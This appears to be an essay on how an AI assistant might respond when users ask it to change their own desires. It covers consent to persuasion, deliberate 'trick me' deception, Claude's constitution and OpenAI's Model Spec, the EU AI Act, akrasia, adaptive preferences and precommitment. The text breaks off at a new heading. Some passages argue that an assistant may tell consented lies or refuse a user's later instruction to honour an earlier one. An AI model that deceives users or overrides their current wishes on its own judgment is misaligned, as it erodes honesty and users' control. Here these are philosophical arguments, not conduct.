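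Hardly anyone who asks an assistant to change what they want will specify which methods it may use, on what subject, or for how long, and someone who wants to like mushrooms shouldn't have to. A sensible default is to read a vague request as permission to use mild methods for a short time, only on the subject the person mentioned, and to ask before doing anything stronger. This default errs toward caution because the person can always ask for more, whereas a change that goes too far may remove the desire that would have led them to complain.

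### Information, reminders, penalties and pressure

Take a man who writes, "I hate exercise and I want to like it. Help me." What has he agreed to?

A man who asks an assistant to help him want to exercise has certainly agreed to be given information. The assistant can tell him that walking counts, that he could go with a friend, and that many people who dislike gyms enjoy swimming. It needn't give equal time to the case against exercising, because he has already decided which desire he wants to have. But he hasn't agreed to a selection of facts that would mislead him. If he mentions that his knee hurts on stairs, the assistant should tell him that running might make it worse, even though this may reduce his enthusiasm.

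Reminders go a little further because they reach him when he isn't asking for anything. A message at seven in the morning may be welcome, but the same message on a shared screen at work reveals a private resolution to his colleagues. The assistant should ask him when and where he wants to receive them.

The shopper's waiting period adds friction, which makes an action slower or more complicated. Franklin and colleagues describe friction as a common mechanism in "sludge", the behavioral economist Richard Thaler's word for techniques that serve the designer's interests at the user's expense. A shop uses sludge when it makes customers click through five screens to cancel a subscription. The shopper's 24-hour wait works in much the same way, but he chose it and he benefits from it. If the assistant later applied the wait to his groceries as well, it would be doing more than he asked.

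Penalties need more explicit agreement. An app could take $50 from the man's account whenever he misses a workout and send it to a political party he detests. Asking for help doesn't authorize anyone to spend his money, so he would have to agree to the amount, what counts as a missed workout, and who decides whether to excuse him when he says he was ill. Penalties may also fail to change what he wants. He could go to the gym three times a week, dislike exercise as much as ever, and resent the app as well.

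Emotional pressure is harder to judge because it can consist entirely of true statements. Say the man once mentioned that his daughter worries about his health. The assistant could bring this up as a relevant consideration while he is deciding whether to make a plan. It could also send "Your daughter is worried about you" every morning at six, when he is tired and easily made to feel guilty. Franklin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that an influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The reminder probably engages that capacity the first time, but hardly at all by the twentieth.

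Some people like being bullied, within limits, and ask an assistant to talk like a drill sergeant. The assistant can agree. It can insult a user's push-ups but shouldn't mock his divorce, which he presumably didn't mean to include. It also shouldn't save its insults for when he feels low. Brown recounts that, according to a leaked Facebook strategy document, the company could tell when young people felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Someone who confides in an assistant every evening gives it much better information of this kind, and a request for tough talk isn't permission to use that information.

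### "Trick me into liking exercise"

Suppose a man writes, "Trick me into liking exercise." Most people who write this probably want exercise to be more fun. The assistant could suggest a walking route that ends at a good bakery, or an audiobook thriller that he saves for walks. These are tricks in the everyday sense, and they work even on someone who knows about them. An assistant should try them first, and often they will be enough.

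But he may mean it literally. He might want the assistant to tell him he has walked two miles when he has walked three, or that his times are improving when they aren't. Does his consent make this all right?

There is a good case that a person's request permits an assistant to influence him in hidden ways. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as something done without the target's permission, and they think a person can be manipulated even if he knows about it and understands how it works. On their account, then, secrecy doesn't make an influence manipulative, and a hidden influence that he has asked for may not be manipulation. Similarly, people pay to see magicians, and a runner might ask her coach to lie about how many laps are left. Refusing the request would also mean overruling him about his own mind, in a matter that mainly affects him. And the change would come about because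 he wanted it, whereas most of the advertising he sees tries to influence him without being asked.

In contrast, the philosopher Ben Colburn, as summarized by Franklin and colleagues, argues that changing people's preferences by subliminal or unconscious means interferes with their autonomy, because they cannot correctly understand why they have the new preferences. If the man comes to enjoy running because he falsely believes he is getting faster, he is wrong about why he enjoys it. His request partly answers this objection. He knows that he asked for tricks and that the assistant is probably using one, and if the assistant explains everything in June, he will understand how he came to enjoy running. Until then, though, he can't assess the assistant's method or object to it.

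In practice, the man can't approve a particular trick in advance without spoiling it. He can only approve a kind of trick and let the assistant choose the rest. He may then rely on what it tells him for purposes that neither of them considered. If it tells him that his fitness is improving, he might enter a ten-mile race or ignore his breathlessness. If he then has chest pain and asks the assistant whether it matters, he needs to be sure that the answer isn't another trick. The coach's lie is safer because it concerns one number, and the runner learns the truth at the finish line. The coach can also see who is asking, but the assistant may not know if the man's brother typed the request on the man's phone as a joke.

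So consent can make a deception acceptable, but only a fairly small one. The man should have agreed to that kind of lie, he should have no reason to rely on the false information for anything else, and he should learn the truth at a time he has chosen. Miscounting his laps on a safe track meets these conditions, but inventing heart-rate readings or promising to deceive him in whatever way works best would not.

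### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its account of how the model should think and behave. In the announcement, Anthropic said it wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". That favors helping the smoker and leaving the professor's romance novels alone. Under the constitution, Claude should also give weight to users' long-term flourishing, and users' reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. A man who lets Claude plan his walks for years may endorse that reliance, but he probably wouldn't if he found he could no longer leave the house without a pep talk.

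Claude should generally put ethics, which includes high standards of honesty, ahead of helpfulness when the two appear to conflict. This weighs against granting a request for lies. The request is easier to reconcile with honesty if the man sets it up as a game with known rules, because then neither he nor Claude takes the lap count for a sincere report. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behavior may not always match the document.

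OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) commits not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". It also tries to avoid paternalism by making many of its rules defaults that users can override. OpenAI has since revised the document. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the latest version with an earlier one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reports no change to the "red line" principles, which include the commitment on manipulation and autonomy. That commitment most obviously applies to a company or government that uses a model to steer other people, and it is less clear how it applies to someone who wants an assistant to steer them.

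The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organized around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A waiting period that the shopper designed himself would seem to strengthen that ability, unlike a stream of lies about his bank balance.

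A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec concerns users who might think differently on reflection, such as someone about to send an angry email. Under this passage, the model may raise what the person has overlooked and help her think it through, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". An assistant may therefore mention to the smoker that she has regretted her midnight cigarettes before, but it may not start trying to reduce her craving because it concludes that she would ask for help if she thought about it.

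On users' long-term interests, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the aim as benefiting users, rather than raising revenue or keeping them on the site when that does them no good. An assistant that chatted with the man about exercise all evening while he sat would fail that standard, even if he enjoyed the conversation.

These principles don't settle hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and don't teach a reader, or the model, what to do in hard cases. The man who asks for lies is a hard case because respecting his choice conflicts with respecting his ability to choose.

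### The European Union's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act regulates manipulation mainly on the basis of harm. Franklin and colleagues quote the draft of Article 5, which prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques to materially distort a person's behavior in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The adopted article is broader in some respects and also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

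The article makes no general exception for people who consent. Consent appears in Recital 29, part of the preamble that guides how courts and regulators read the law. Under that recital, the ban should not affect medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, that follows the applicable law and medical standards, for example by getting the patient's explicit consent. A clinic that treats nicotine dependence could therefore use an AI system in ways that might otherwise look manipulative, if its patients consent and it meets medical standards.

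A general-purpose chatbot told "trick me" is not obviously providing medical treatment, so the recital might not cover it even with the man's consent. It would more likely fall outside the ban because miscounting his laps does him no significant harm. That defense would be much weaker if he had a heart condition and the assistant persuaded him he was fit enough to race, even if he had asked it to say whatever would get him running.

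## When the impulse may be wiser than the reflective wish

The smoker is easy to side with partly because quitting is good for her, just as exercise is good for the man who wants to like it. When someone's reflective preference is also sensible, it is hard to tell whether it deserves help because the person has reflected or because it is sensible. We can separate these two reasons by looking at cases where a person thinks a matter over and reaches a terrible conclusion. The example philosophers have discussed most comes from a novel.

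### Huckleberry Finn's weakness

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, a Missouri boy named Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience troubles him. Everyone he knows regards slaves as property, so he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. He resolves to paddle ashore and report Jim, and immediately feels "light as a feather". Then Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has. Two men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on his raft is white or black. He tries to tell them the truth but can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He blames this on weakness, thinking he hasn't "the spunk of a rabbit".

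On Frankfurt's account, Huck has a second-order volition. He wants his wish to do right to overcome his reluctance to turn Jim in, which he sees as a failing. Suppose he told an AI assistant, "I keep going soft about this. Help me stick to what I know is right." The request would be sincere and about his own will. An assistant should refuse it for Jim's sake, since harm to other people can outweigh a request. Huck's case also casts doubt on the idea that the side of a person that can give reasons has the better reasons.

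Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that Huck's principles and arguments all favor turning Jim in, and that he has only a feeling against it. When Jim calls him a friend, Huck just feels sick, without thinking about what friends owe each other. Bennett describes this as sympathy defeating a bad morality. He thinks Huck goes wrong afterward, by giving up on morality and deciding to do whatever comes handiest, when he could have kept some principles and revised them in light of his sympathies. Bennett's real-life example is the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist.

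Bennett doesn't give his sympathies a "blank cheque", though. If a sick child screams when his mother tries to hand him to the doctor, she may be wrong to give in to her pity. Principles also help people behave decently on days when they are too angry or depressed to feel much for anyone. So feelings and principles can correct each other, but Bennett offers no general way to tell which needs correcting.

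In *Moral Worth*, the philosopher Arpaly argues that Huck Finn acts for a good reason when he doesn't turn Jim in, though he doesn't know it is a good reason. If he spared Jim out of mere squeamishness, he did the right thing by luck. But on the raft Huck has been taking in evidence, without thinking about it, that Jim is a person like himself. They share a language, superstitions and a good deal of ignorance, and at one point Huck surprises himself by apologizing to Jim. On this reading, Huck is reluctant to turn Jim in because Jim is a person, which is also what makes it wrong to turn him in. Arpaly calls doing the right thing against your own best judgment "inverse akrasia", from the Greek word for acting against that judgment.

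Some philosophers dispute whether Huck deserves praise. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck and reports James Montmarquet's argument that Huck doesn't deserve praise because he lacks the belief that he should help Jim. An assistant doesn't need to settle this, since it isn't praising anyone.

Holton raises a more relevant objection in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, where he doubts that Huck acts against his judgment at all. When Twain performed the episode on a reading tour, he added a line in which Huck can't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Holton concludes that Huck is confused and has no judgment about what is best when he lies. If so, the message Huck might have typed would be misleading, because he would have written it during the short spell when he felt easy about turning Jim in. An assistant would see a firm resolution and no sign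 of the doubts he had before and after.

### Quitting for reasons you haven't noticed

Arpaly makes a similar claim about decisions that have nothing to do with morality. *acting rationally* (2019), a philosophy blog post, retells an example from a paper Arpaly published in 2000. Emily is working toward a doctorate in chemistry and believes, after reflection, that she should finish. But she is dissatisfied and unmotivated, with good reason. Her talents lie elsewhere and the program doesn't fit her interests, though she never considers these facts when she deliberates. One day she quits on impulse, and she might well call herself irrational. A few years later, settled in another job, she can explain why she left. Arpaly argues that Emily was more rational in quitting than she would have been in staying.

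Arpaly isn't advising anyone to act against their best judgment. *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post that defends Arpaly's view, distinguishes an account of rationality from an instruction manual. Nobody can follow the instruction "ignore your best judgment", because deciding to follow it would change the judgment. But a person can still do well to act against their best judgment. The post gives the example of a new mother who, while depressed or temporarily insane, judges that she ought to abandon her baby and can't bring herself to do it. Her friends would be relieved that her attachment to the baby stopped her.

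An assistant is in roughly the same position as those friends, though it knows her less well. Emily can't apply Arpaly's point to herself, but someone else might notice that she describes every day in the lab as a chore and writes at length about the class she teaches. An assistant could point this out, which would give her something new to consider.

In *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, Hinchman (2012) denies that akrasia can be rational but tries to preserve what is right in Arpaly's view. His argument depends on how to read the rule that people should intend to do what they judge best.

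- On the narrow reading, if Emily judges that she should stay, rationality requires her to intend to stay.
- On the wide reading, rationality requires only that she not combine the judgment with a failure to intend. She can fix the mismatch by forming the intention or by giving up the judgment.

Hinchman calls the first repair "downstream" reasoning and the second "upstream". He thinks Emily would be reasoning upstream if her reluctance led her to reasonably mistrust her judgment and she gave it up for that reason. Losing the judgment through forgetfulness or confusion wouldn't count. A smoker who lapses and decides that smoking is fine has also moved upstream, but she would need a reason to mistrust her judgment against smoking other than finding it unpleasant to live by.

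A rough test of whether an impulse is wise is to ask what would make it go away. Emily's dissatisfaction would probably lift in a program that suited her, so it is worth finding out what she is responding to before anyone weakens an impulse like hers. The smoker's craving is mostly evidence that she is used to nicotine, since it would be just as strong if tobacco were twice as deadly.

### Hunger, attraction and rest

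A twenty-year-old woman writes that she has anorexia, that she is hungry all the time, and that she wants help to stop giving in. She regards the hunger as an intruder and her control over it as an achievement. She would defend this view when calm, and she plans her days around it. On the face of it, Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman would all have to call her wish to resist her own and the hunger alien.

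By the rough test, her hunger is well founded, because it responds to her body's need for food. Her wish is much less so. Anorexia has one of the highest death rates of any mental illness. Prolonged hunger also makes people preoccupied with food and makes it hard to concentrate, even if they have never had an eating disorder, so her judgment about eating is partly a product of the condition she wants help to continue. On the "reasons-responsive" theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person governs herself only if her motives, or the thinking behind them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. If nothing she could learn about the danger to her heart would change her wish, then on these theories the wish lacks the authority that the smoker's wish has.

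An assistant shouldn't help her resist hunger, even mildly or briefly. It can tell her so kindly, ask how she is, and help her reach a doctor or an eating-disorder service, urgently if she has fainted or has chest pain. Many people with anorexia also want to recover, sometimes on the same day that they want to keep restricting food, and an assistant can help with that wish, for instance by drafting a message to her sister. But an assistant shouldn't treat every mention of hunger as a symptom. A man who wants to get through the last hour of a Ramadan fast has an ordinary reason for asking, and unless something else he writes suggests an eating disorder, answering him with a crisis line would be insulting and useless.

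A 22-year-old man writes that he is attracted to men and wants this to stop. He lives with his parents, who have told him that a gay son would not be welcome in their house. There is nothing wrong with his attraction, so it deserves protection even if it isn't wise and isn't a warning sign, as hunger would be. The harm comes from his parents' reaction and from attempts to remove the attraction. Major medical and psychological associations oppose such attempts because there is no good evidence that they work and because people who have gone through them report more depression and more suicide attempts. Someone who tries and fails may also blame himself for not wanting the change enough.

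The history of his wish matters too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes John Christman's theory that a desire acquired through brainwashing is not autonomous. Family pressure is seldom brainwashing, so the "relational" theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia may fit him better. They hold that other people can keep someone's reasoning from being truly his own by depriving him of the self-respect or self-trust he needs to form a point of view.

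An assistant could ask him whether he would still want to change if his parents were happy to meet a boyfriend. If he says no, his goal is to keep his family, and the assistant can help him think about whether to tell them anything, which relatives might take his side, and where he could live if it goes badly. If he says yes, perhaps from religious conviction, the assistant still has no safe way to remove the attraction. It should say so and respect what he decides about relationships, including a decision not to have any. It should also remember that his parents may read his messages.

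The last request comes from a 41-year-old man who has worked seventy hours a week since the spring. He writes that he keeps wanting to lie down on Saturdays, that his colleagues don't seem to need to, and that he would like to stop wanting rest. As with Emily, his impulse may be wiser than his wish to be rid of it. His tiredness may come from the hours, from an illness he hasn't noticed, or from a job that no longer suits him. Losing the wish to rest would fix none of these and would leave him less inclined to do anything about his tiredness.

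His wish may be reflective and still too narrow. *multiplicity self narrative and akrasia* (2014) argues that a person can rationally make two best judgments at once, one more comprehensive than the other, and rationally act on the less comprehensive one. The man may judge that he should work through the weekend when he considers only the product launch, but that he should sleep when he also considers his two daughters and his blood pressure. If he wrote to the assistant from his desk at ten at night, he was probably thinking about the launch.

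Unlike the woman with anorexia, he may have a good reason for a small part of what he asks. If the launch is nine days away, an assistant can help him decide what to drop, get through the remaining work, and schedule two days off afterward. This treats his wish for rest as sound and only delays acting on it.

### The fox and the grapes

The man of twenty-two might instead ask to stop wanting a boyfriend, because he can't have both a boyfriend and his parents' approval. A preference formed by adjusting to limited options is an *adaptive preference*, a term that *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) made standard.

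The title chapter of *Sour grapes* (2016 in the current edition) uses the fable behind its title to criticize utilitarians who judge social choices by how well they satisfy people's wants. A hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Since he thinks they are sour, a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping them from him. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them out of reach.

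Holton notes that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration, because the fox comes to believe something false about the grapes, when he could have just stopped wanting them. Holton also gives another of Elster's objections to utilitarianism, which is that if people's desires adapted without limit, the rule "satisfy their desires" would give no guidance, because any outcome would satisfy them.

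Elster distinguishes two ways desires can come to fit the world. One is the blind process that changes the fox's desires "behind his back". LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this process as an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something unattainable, and notes that Elster was describing only one of several kinds of adaptation. The other is deliberate character planning, in which a person sets out to have desires that fit the world, as a Stoic or Buddhist might. Franklin and colleagues note that Colburn's objection to hidden influence leaves room for such planning, which people do themselves.

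Suppose a woman of forty-six has given up fertility treatment after nine years and asks for help to stop wanting a baby. Her request is character planning, because she knows what she wants, why she can't have it and what she is asking for. La Fontaine ends his version of the fable by asking whether the fox didn't do better than complain, and in her case giving up the desire may be better than complaining.

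An assistant could still turn her plan into sour grapes by encouraging her to believe that parents are miserable and children ungrateful. She would then lose the desire the way the fox did, by acquiring a false belief. The chapter opens with the economist Serge Kolm's remark that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if he hadn't reached it through an illusion about the grapes. The woman can instead come to want a baby less while still believing that having one would have been wonderful.

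A deliberate request can also come from an adaptive wish. Suppose another woman asks to stop wanting a nursing degree because her husband keeps saying she is too old for college. She is planning the change openly, but his remarks may have led her, without her noticing, to believe she can't have the degree, and perhaps to feel embarrassed at wanting it. So an assistant should ask what makes a goal unattainable before helping someone stop wanting it. Nobody can undo the first woman's infertility, but the second could apply to a college with evening classes. The man of twenty-two is more like the second woman, because his obstacle is what other people will tolerate.

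Even honest character planning may fail. Elster says in his preface that he had earlier been too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own characters. Some states come about only as by-products of doing something else. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, and a woman who checks every evening whether she still wants a baby will probably find that she does. Helping her plan her weekends, or see more of her nieces if she would enjoy that, may do more good than exercises aimed at the desire itself.

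### Changing the wish instead

When a wish and an impulse conflict, a person can resolve the conflict by giving up the wish. *It's Easy Being Free* argues that this may be the more rational option, because people's second-order volitions arguably respond to reasons better than their first-order desires. People also readily revise their ideas of themselves to escape an uncomfortable conflict. The paper treats this as a problem for Frankfurt, since it makes freedom look too easy.

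Still, giving up the wish is sometimes right. The tired man could stop despising himself for needing his Saturdays, and the twenty-two-year-old could come to see nothing wrong with being attracted to men. Both have grounds for the kind of mistrust Hinchman requires, because the tired man is judging himself while exhausted and the younger man formed his wish under a threat. The smoker who makes peace with cigarettes to avoid the discomfort of quitting has no such grounds.

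But both men asked an assistant to change a first-order desire. If it quietly works on the second-order desire instead, it is changing a preference neither man asked it to change, even if the result is an improvement. It can raise the possibility openly by asking, "Would you rather lose this feeling, or stop being ashamed of it?"

### Deferring, protecting and asking

The simplest policy for an assistant is to defer to the reflective wish, and this has a respectable history. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin wanted to explain which decisions deserve protection. Roughly, a decision deserves protection if it expresses the person's own values, and may not if she makes it from weakness of will, against her better judgment. The idea can protect decisions from paternalism, which is interference with someone's choices for their own good. It also explains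 why a friend might hide the smoker's cigarettes at her request. But if the woman with anorexia eats a sandwich at midnight against her better judgment, eating it is the weak-willed decision and so loses protection.

Judging by the person's welfare gives the right answer in her case, but whoever judges it can be mistaken. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. An assistant that relied on expert opinion about welfare in 1965 would have tried to give the 22-year-old man what he asked for.

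Asking what the person would want if they were calm, well informed and unhurried may not avoid this, because choosing those conditions already expresses a preference about preferences, as Franklin and colleagues point out. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and Franklin and colleagues cite research suggesting that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes "anti-reflectivist" theories, on which someone's conduct can show what she truly cares about better than her considered judgments do. On such a theory, eating the midnight sandwich might be better evidence of what she cares about than her reflective wish.

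The third policy is to help the person examine the conflict before changing either side. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) lends this some support by treating autonomy more as something people claim, dispute and resolve in practice than as a fact about how their desires are arranged. An assistant can't inspect that arrangement, but it can explain why a request seems worrying, and the person can argue back.

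Huck's case shows how examining a conflict can go wrong. He did examine his, but every argument he could think of favored turning Jim in. If an assistant had asked him for the considerations on each side, he would have listed only reasons to do so. It would have been better to ask what he felt when Jim called him a friend, and what he had learned about Jim on the raft. Some people also need time more than questions. In a second version of Emily's story in *acting rationally*, she absorbs the reasons for leaving over three years, without ever deliberating, until it dawns on her that she should go.

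Examination seems the best of the three approaches for most conflicts of this kind. It would be excessive for small or easily reversed changes, such as coming to like mushrooms, where an assistant can defer to the man's wish. An assistant also shouldn't help the woman with anorexia resist hunger, however well she explains herself, because where grave harm is likely, it has to decide based on welfare.

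An adult who has thought about what he wants may find these questions patronizing. He asked for help and was asked about his parents, while the smoker got a plan immediately because the developers happen to share her opinion of smoking. A company that decides which wishes need examining applies its own values to everyone who uses its product.

Part of the reply is that an assistant that defers to the wish is also taking a side, because the tiredness and the attraction it helps remove belong to the person as much as the wish does. Asking a question takes a minute and leaves the decision with the person.

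This doesn't justify refusing. It would be more honest to admit that refusing the woman with anorexia is paternalistic and to defend it on other grounds. The illness may kill her, and it impairs the judgment she would need to change her mind. Refusing also doesn't force her to do anything. Few requests come close to meeting that standard.

In other cases, an assistant can make the questions less patronizing by asking them evenhandedly and knowing when to stop. Being evenhanded includes asking the smoker what she gets from smoking. Suppose the tired man replies that the next nine days matter a great deal to him, that he has seen a doctor, and that he knows what he is giving up. The assistant should then help him get through those days without bringing up his health again every evening.

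## When a person takes the request back

The tired man wanted to rest and, on the same evening, wished he didn't want to. People's wants also change over time, which leaves an assistant with conflicting instructions from the same person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier. She tells it to refuse any requests she later makes for unhealthy food. Some time afterward, she tells it to disregard what she said earlier and help her order fast food.

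Alice's second message is a revocation, a later instruction that cancels an earlier request. Usually the assistant should follow the later instruction. If she books a table at seven and then asks for eight, she wants eight. Here, though, she expected the second message and asked the assistant in advance not to obey it. An assistant that gives in the first time she wants a burger hasn't given her the help she asked for. Refusing also wouldn't mean acting on a guess about what she would decide if she thought about it, because she has already thought about it and decided.

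In her second message she also asks for two things, a meal tonight and an end to the whole arrangement, but she may want only the meal. Someone who has eaten well for five weeks and wants a burger after a bad day may be happy to go back to lentils tomorrow. If so, the assistant would be wrong to treat her craving as a decision to quit and delete her plan.

### Ulysses and the Sirens

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he tells them to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. He begs, and they do so. Once the ship is out of earshot, they untie him.

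This is the standard example of *precommitment*, a step taken now to make a later choice harder, costlier or impossible. In a psychiatric "Ulysses contract", someone with, say, bipolar disorder agrees while well to treatment they expect to refuse during an episode. Dutch law provides for such documents.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, uses the story of Ulysses to argue against honoring every later request for a revision, because refusing one protects a person's agency when their surroundings will predictably "capture" them. This is right about Ulysses, who knew where the danger was, when it would end and what he would say when he heard the song. An assistant knows much less about Alice. It can see that she wants a burger at nine in the evening, but she might want one because she is tempted or because she has calmly given up on her diet.

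The economist Thomas Schelling, known for analyzing threats and bargaining between nuclear powers, noticed that people use similar tactics on themselves. He described a man who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal, swearing never to smoke again, and three hours later is looking for a shop that is still open. Schelling suggested thinking of the man's earlier and later selves as rivals who take turns being in charge. The earlier self can't argue with the later one, but he can make it harder for him to give in, for example by putting the alarm clock across the room or giving his car keys to a friend.

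Schelling's most drastic example was a Denver clinic for people addicted to cocaine. Patients could write a letter confessing their drug use and leave it with the clinic, which would mail it if they failed a test. A doctor might address his letter to the board that licensed him. Schelling also pointed out that people need someone else for this because a promise to yourself is hard to make binding when you can always release yourself from it. Alice could promise herself to avoid burgers, but by telling the assistant to refuse her, she tried to involve someone else in the promise.

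The psychiatrist George Ainslie was more interested in why people change their minds. In a 1974 experiment, he offered pigeons a little food at once if they pecked a key, or more food a little later if they didn't. Most pecked it almost every time. He then gave them an earlier chance to peck a different key, which stopped the first key from becoming available. Three of the ten pigeons consistently pecked this new key, committing themselves to waiting. Frankfurt would have called the pigeons wantons, so precommitment evidently doesn't require opinions about one's own desires.

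Ainslie's explanation was that a reward's value rises very steeply as the reward gets close. A small reward can therefore outweigh a larger, later one when the small one is about to arrive, much as a low building hides a taller one behind it when you stand right in front of it.

### A cigarette in numbers

Economists often simplify this into *present bias*, which means giving full weight to what happens now and less to everything later. They have modeled people whose plans reverse in this way since Robert Strotz's work in 1955 (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010, *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*).

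In an invented example, a cigarette gives the smoker pleasure worth 6 immediately and causes her harm worth 10 the next day. She counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value, and not smoking is worth 0.

On Monday evening she thinks about whether to smoke on Tuesday. The pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so smoking scores 3 − 5 = −2, and she decides against it. On Tuesday evening the cigarette is in front of her and the pleasure counts in full. Smoking now scores 6 − 5 = +1, so she smokes, although she has learned nothing since Monday.

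Simply caring less about the future wouldn't have this effect. If each day of delay halved the value of things to her, the cigarette would score 3 − 2.5 = +0.5 on Monday and still score 6 − 5 = +1 on Tuesday. She would plan to smoke, then smoke, and probably never write to an assistant about it.

A penalty due on Wednesday would have to exceed 2 to outweigh the +1, because on Tuesday evening she counts it at half its value. A penalty due immediately would only have to exceed 1.

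A penalty that is too small makes things worse. With a penalty of 1, the cigarette still scores +0.5 on Tuesday, so she smokes and incurs the penalty too. On Monday, she values that outcome at −2.5, compared with −2 for smoking without a penalty. Economists call people who correctly predict their own present bias "sophisticated" and people who don't "naive". A sophisticated smoker would choose a penalty above 2 or none at all, while a naive one might think 1 was enough.

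Instead of a penalty, she could have the assistant keep cigarettes out of her grocery deliveries, and agree that any change to this takes a day. If she asks to lift the block at nine on Tuesday evening, it ends at nine on Wednesday evening. So on Tuesday evening she can only choose to have Wednesday's cigarette, not that evening's. Under any arrangement, a cigarette scores −2 when she considers it the evening before, so she has no reason to ask.

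A settled change of mind is different. If she learns she has an illness that will kill her within months, the harm from a cigarette falls from 10 to 4, because most of it would have come later. The next day's cigarette then scores 3 − 2 = +1. She asks on Tuesday, still wants it on Wednesday and gets it, so the delay makes her miss only one evening's smoking.

Ainslie also described a method that needs no penalty, lock or assistant. If the smoker believes that whatever she does tonight she will do again tomorrow, she is choosing between two cigarettes and none. Tonight's is worth +1 and tomorrow's −2, for a total of −1, so she declines. Ainslie called such resolutions personal rules. They are fragile because she can usually think of a reason why tonight doesn't count, such as her birthday. An assistant could help her notice these exceptions by asking whether she is deciding about one cigarette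 or about the week.

### When a day isn't long enough

The one-day delay works in this example because the cigarette loses its pull as soon as it is a day away. Real cravings can last longer. Nicotine withdrawal is usually worst in the first week and can go on for several weeks. If it doubles the pleasure of smoking to 12 throughout the first week, tomorrow's cigarette scores 6 − 5 = +1. The smoker's request then survives the delay, just as it did when she was dying. To screen it out, the assistant would have to wait until the withdrawal was over, perhaps a month, and a smoker with an excellent reason to change her mind would have to wait just as long.

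A naive smoker can also get around the delay by accident. She doesn't expect to smoke on Wednesday, so on Tuesday she sees no harm in having the block lifted just in case. At nine on Wednesday evening, smoking scores +1 again and she is free to order cigarettes. It would help if the assistant asked her to confirm the change on Wednesday morning, when smoking that evening still seems like a bad idea to her.

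Someone may prefer what is available now because the future is uncertain, rather than because they are tempted. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), an article about how people make choices under uncertainty, contrasts people who know they face temptation with people who discount the future because it is uncertain. The first group will value being bound, while the second will want to keep their options open. A nurse who doesn't know her shifts for next week has good reason not to promise three gym visits, and if she cancels one on Thursday, it may only be because she has to work. Offering people a choice between a binding plan and a flexible one can therefore help show which problem they have.

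The calculation also assumes that the pleasure and the harm are known, but people who are full are bad at imagining being hungry. Alice may have made her request just after lunch, when giving up burgers seemed easy.

### Four ways to treat Alice's message

An assistant could follow the latest wish, follow the earlier one, impose a delay, or use a procedure that Alice agreed to when she first asked for help. The table shows what each would mean for three versions of Alice.

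| | She has a sudden craving | She has decided over a month to stop dieting | The diet is making her ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest wish wins | Gets a burger | Plan ends | Plan ends |
| Earlier wish wins | No burger | Plan continues | Plan continues |
| One-day delay | No burger tonight, and probably no request tomorrow | Plan ends tomorrow | Plan ends a day late |
| Agreed procedure | Perhaps one of the two burgers a month she allowed herself | Plan ends after whatever notice she chose | Plan ends at once, if she provided for this |

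If the assistant always follows the latest request, nobody can use it for precommitment, which was what Alice wanted. But she can never withdraw her earlier request if the assistant always holds her to it, since she said "any" future requests and gave no end date. She may have a good reason to withdraw it, for example if she made it on the advice of a doctor who has since changed his mind.

With the delay, the assistant doesn't have to judge whether Alice is being impulsive. It can treat all three versions of her alike, and the next day will separate the two who still want to stop from the one who doesn't. But some requests can't wait. If Alice takes insulin and her blood sugar drops, she needs something sugary within minutes, whatever she once said about soft drinks. All four rules need an exception for emergencies, even if she didn't ask for one.

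An agreed procedure lets her decide such things while she is calm. The assistant might ask, "What should I do if you want a burger anyway?" She could answer that she wants a reminder, a night's wait or a flat refusal, and that the plan should lapse in March unless she renews it. Some habit-change apps already offer "cheat points", which let users depart from a goal now and then without abandoning it. People who want to eat better don't want to negotiate a contract first, though, so one question about what to do if she changes her mind is reasonable, but ten would be tiresome.

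### When canceling is free

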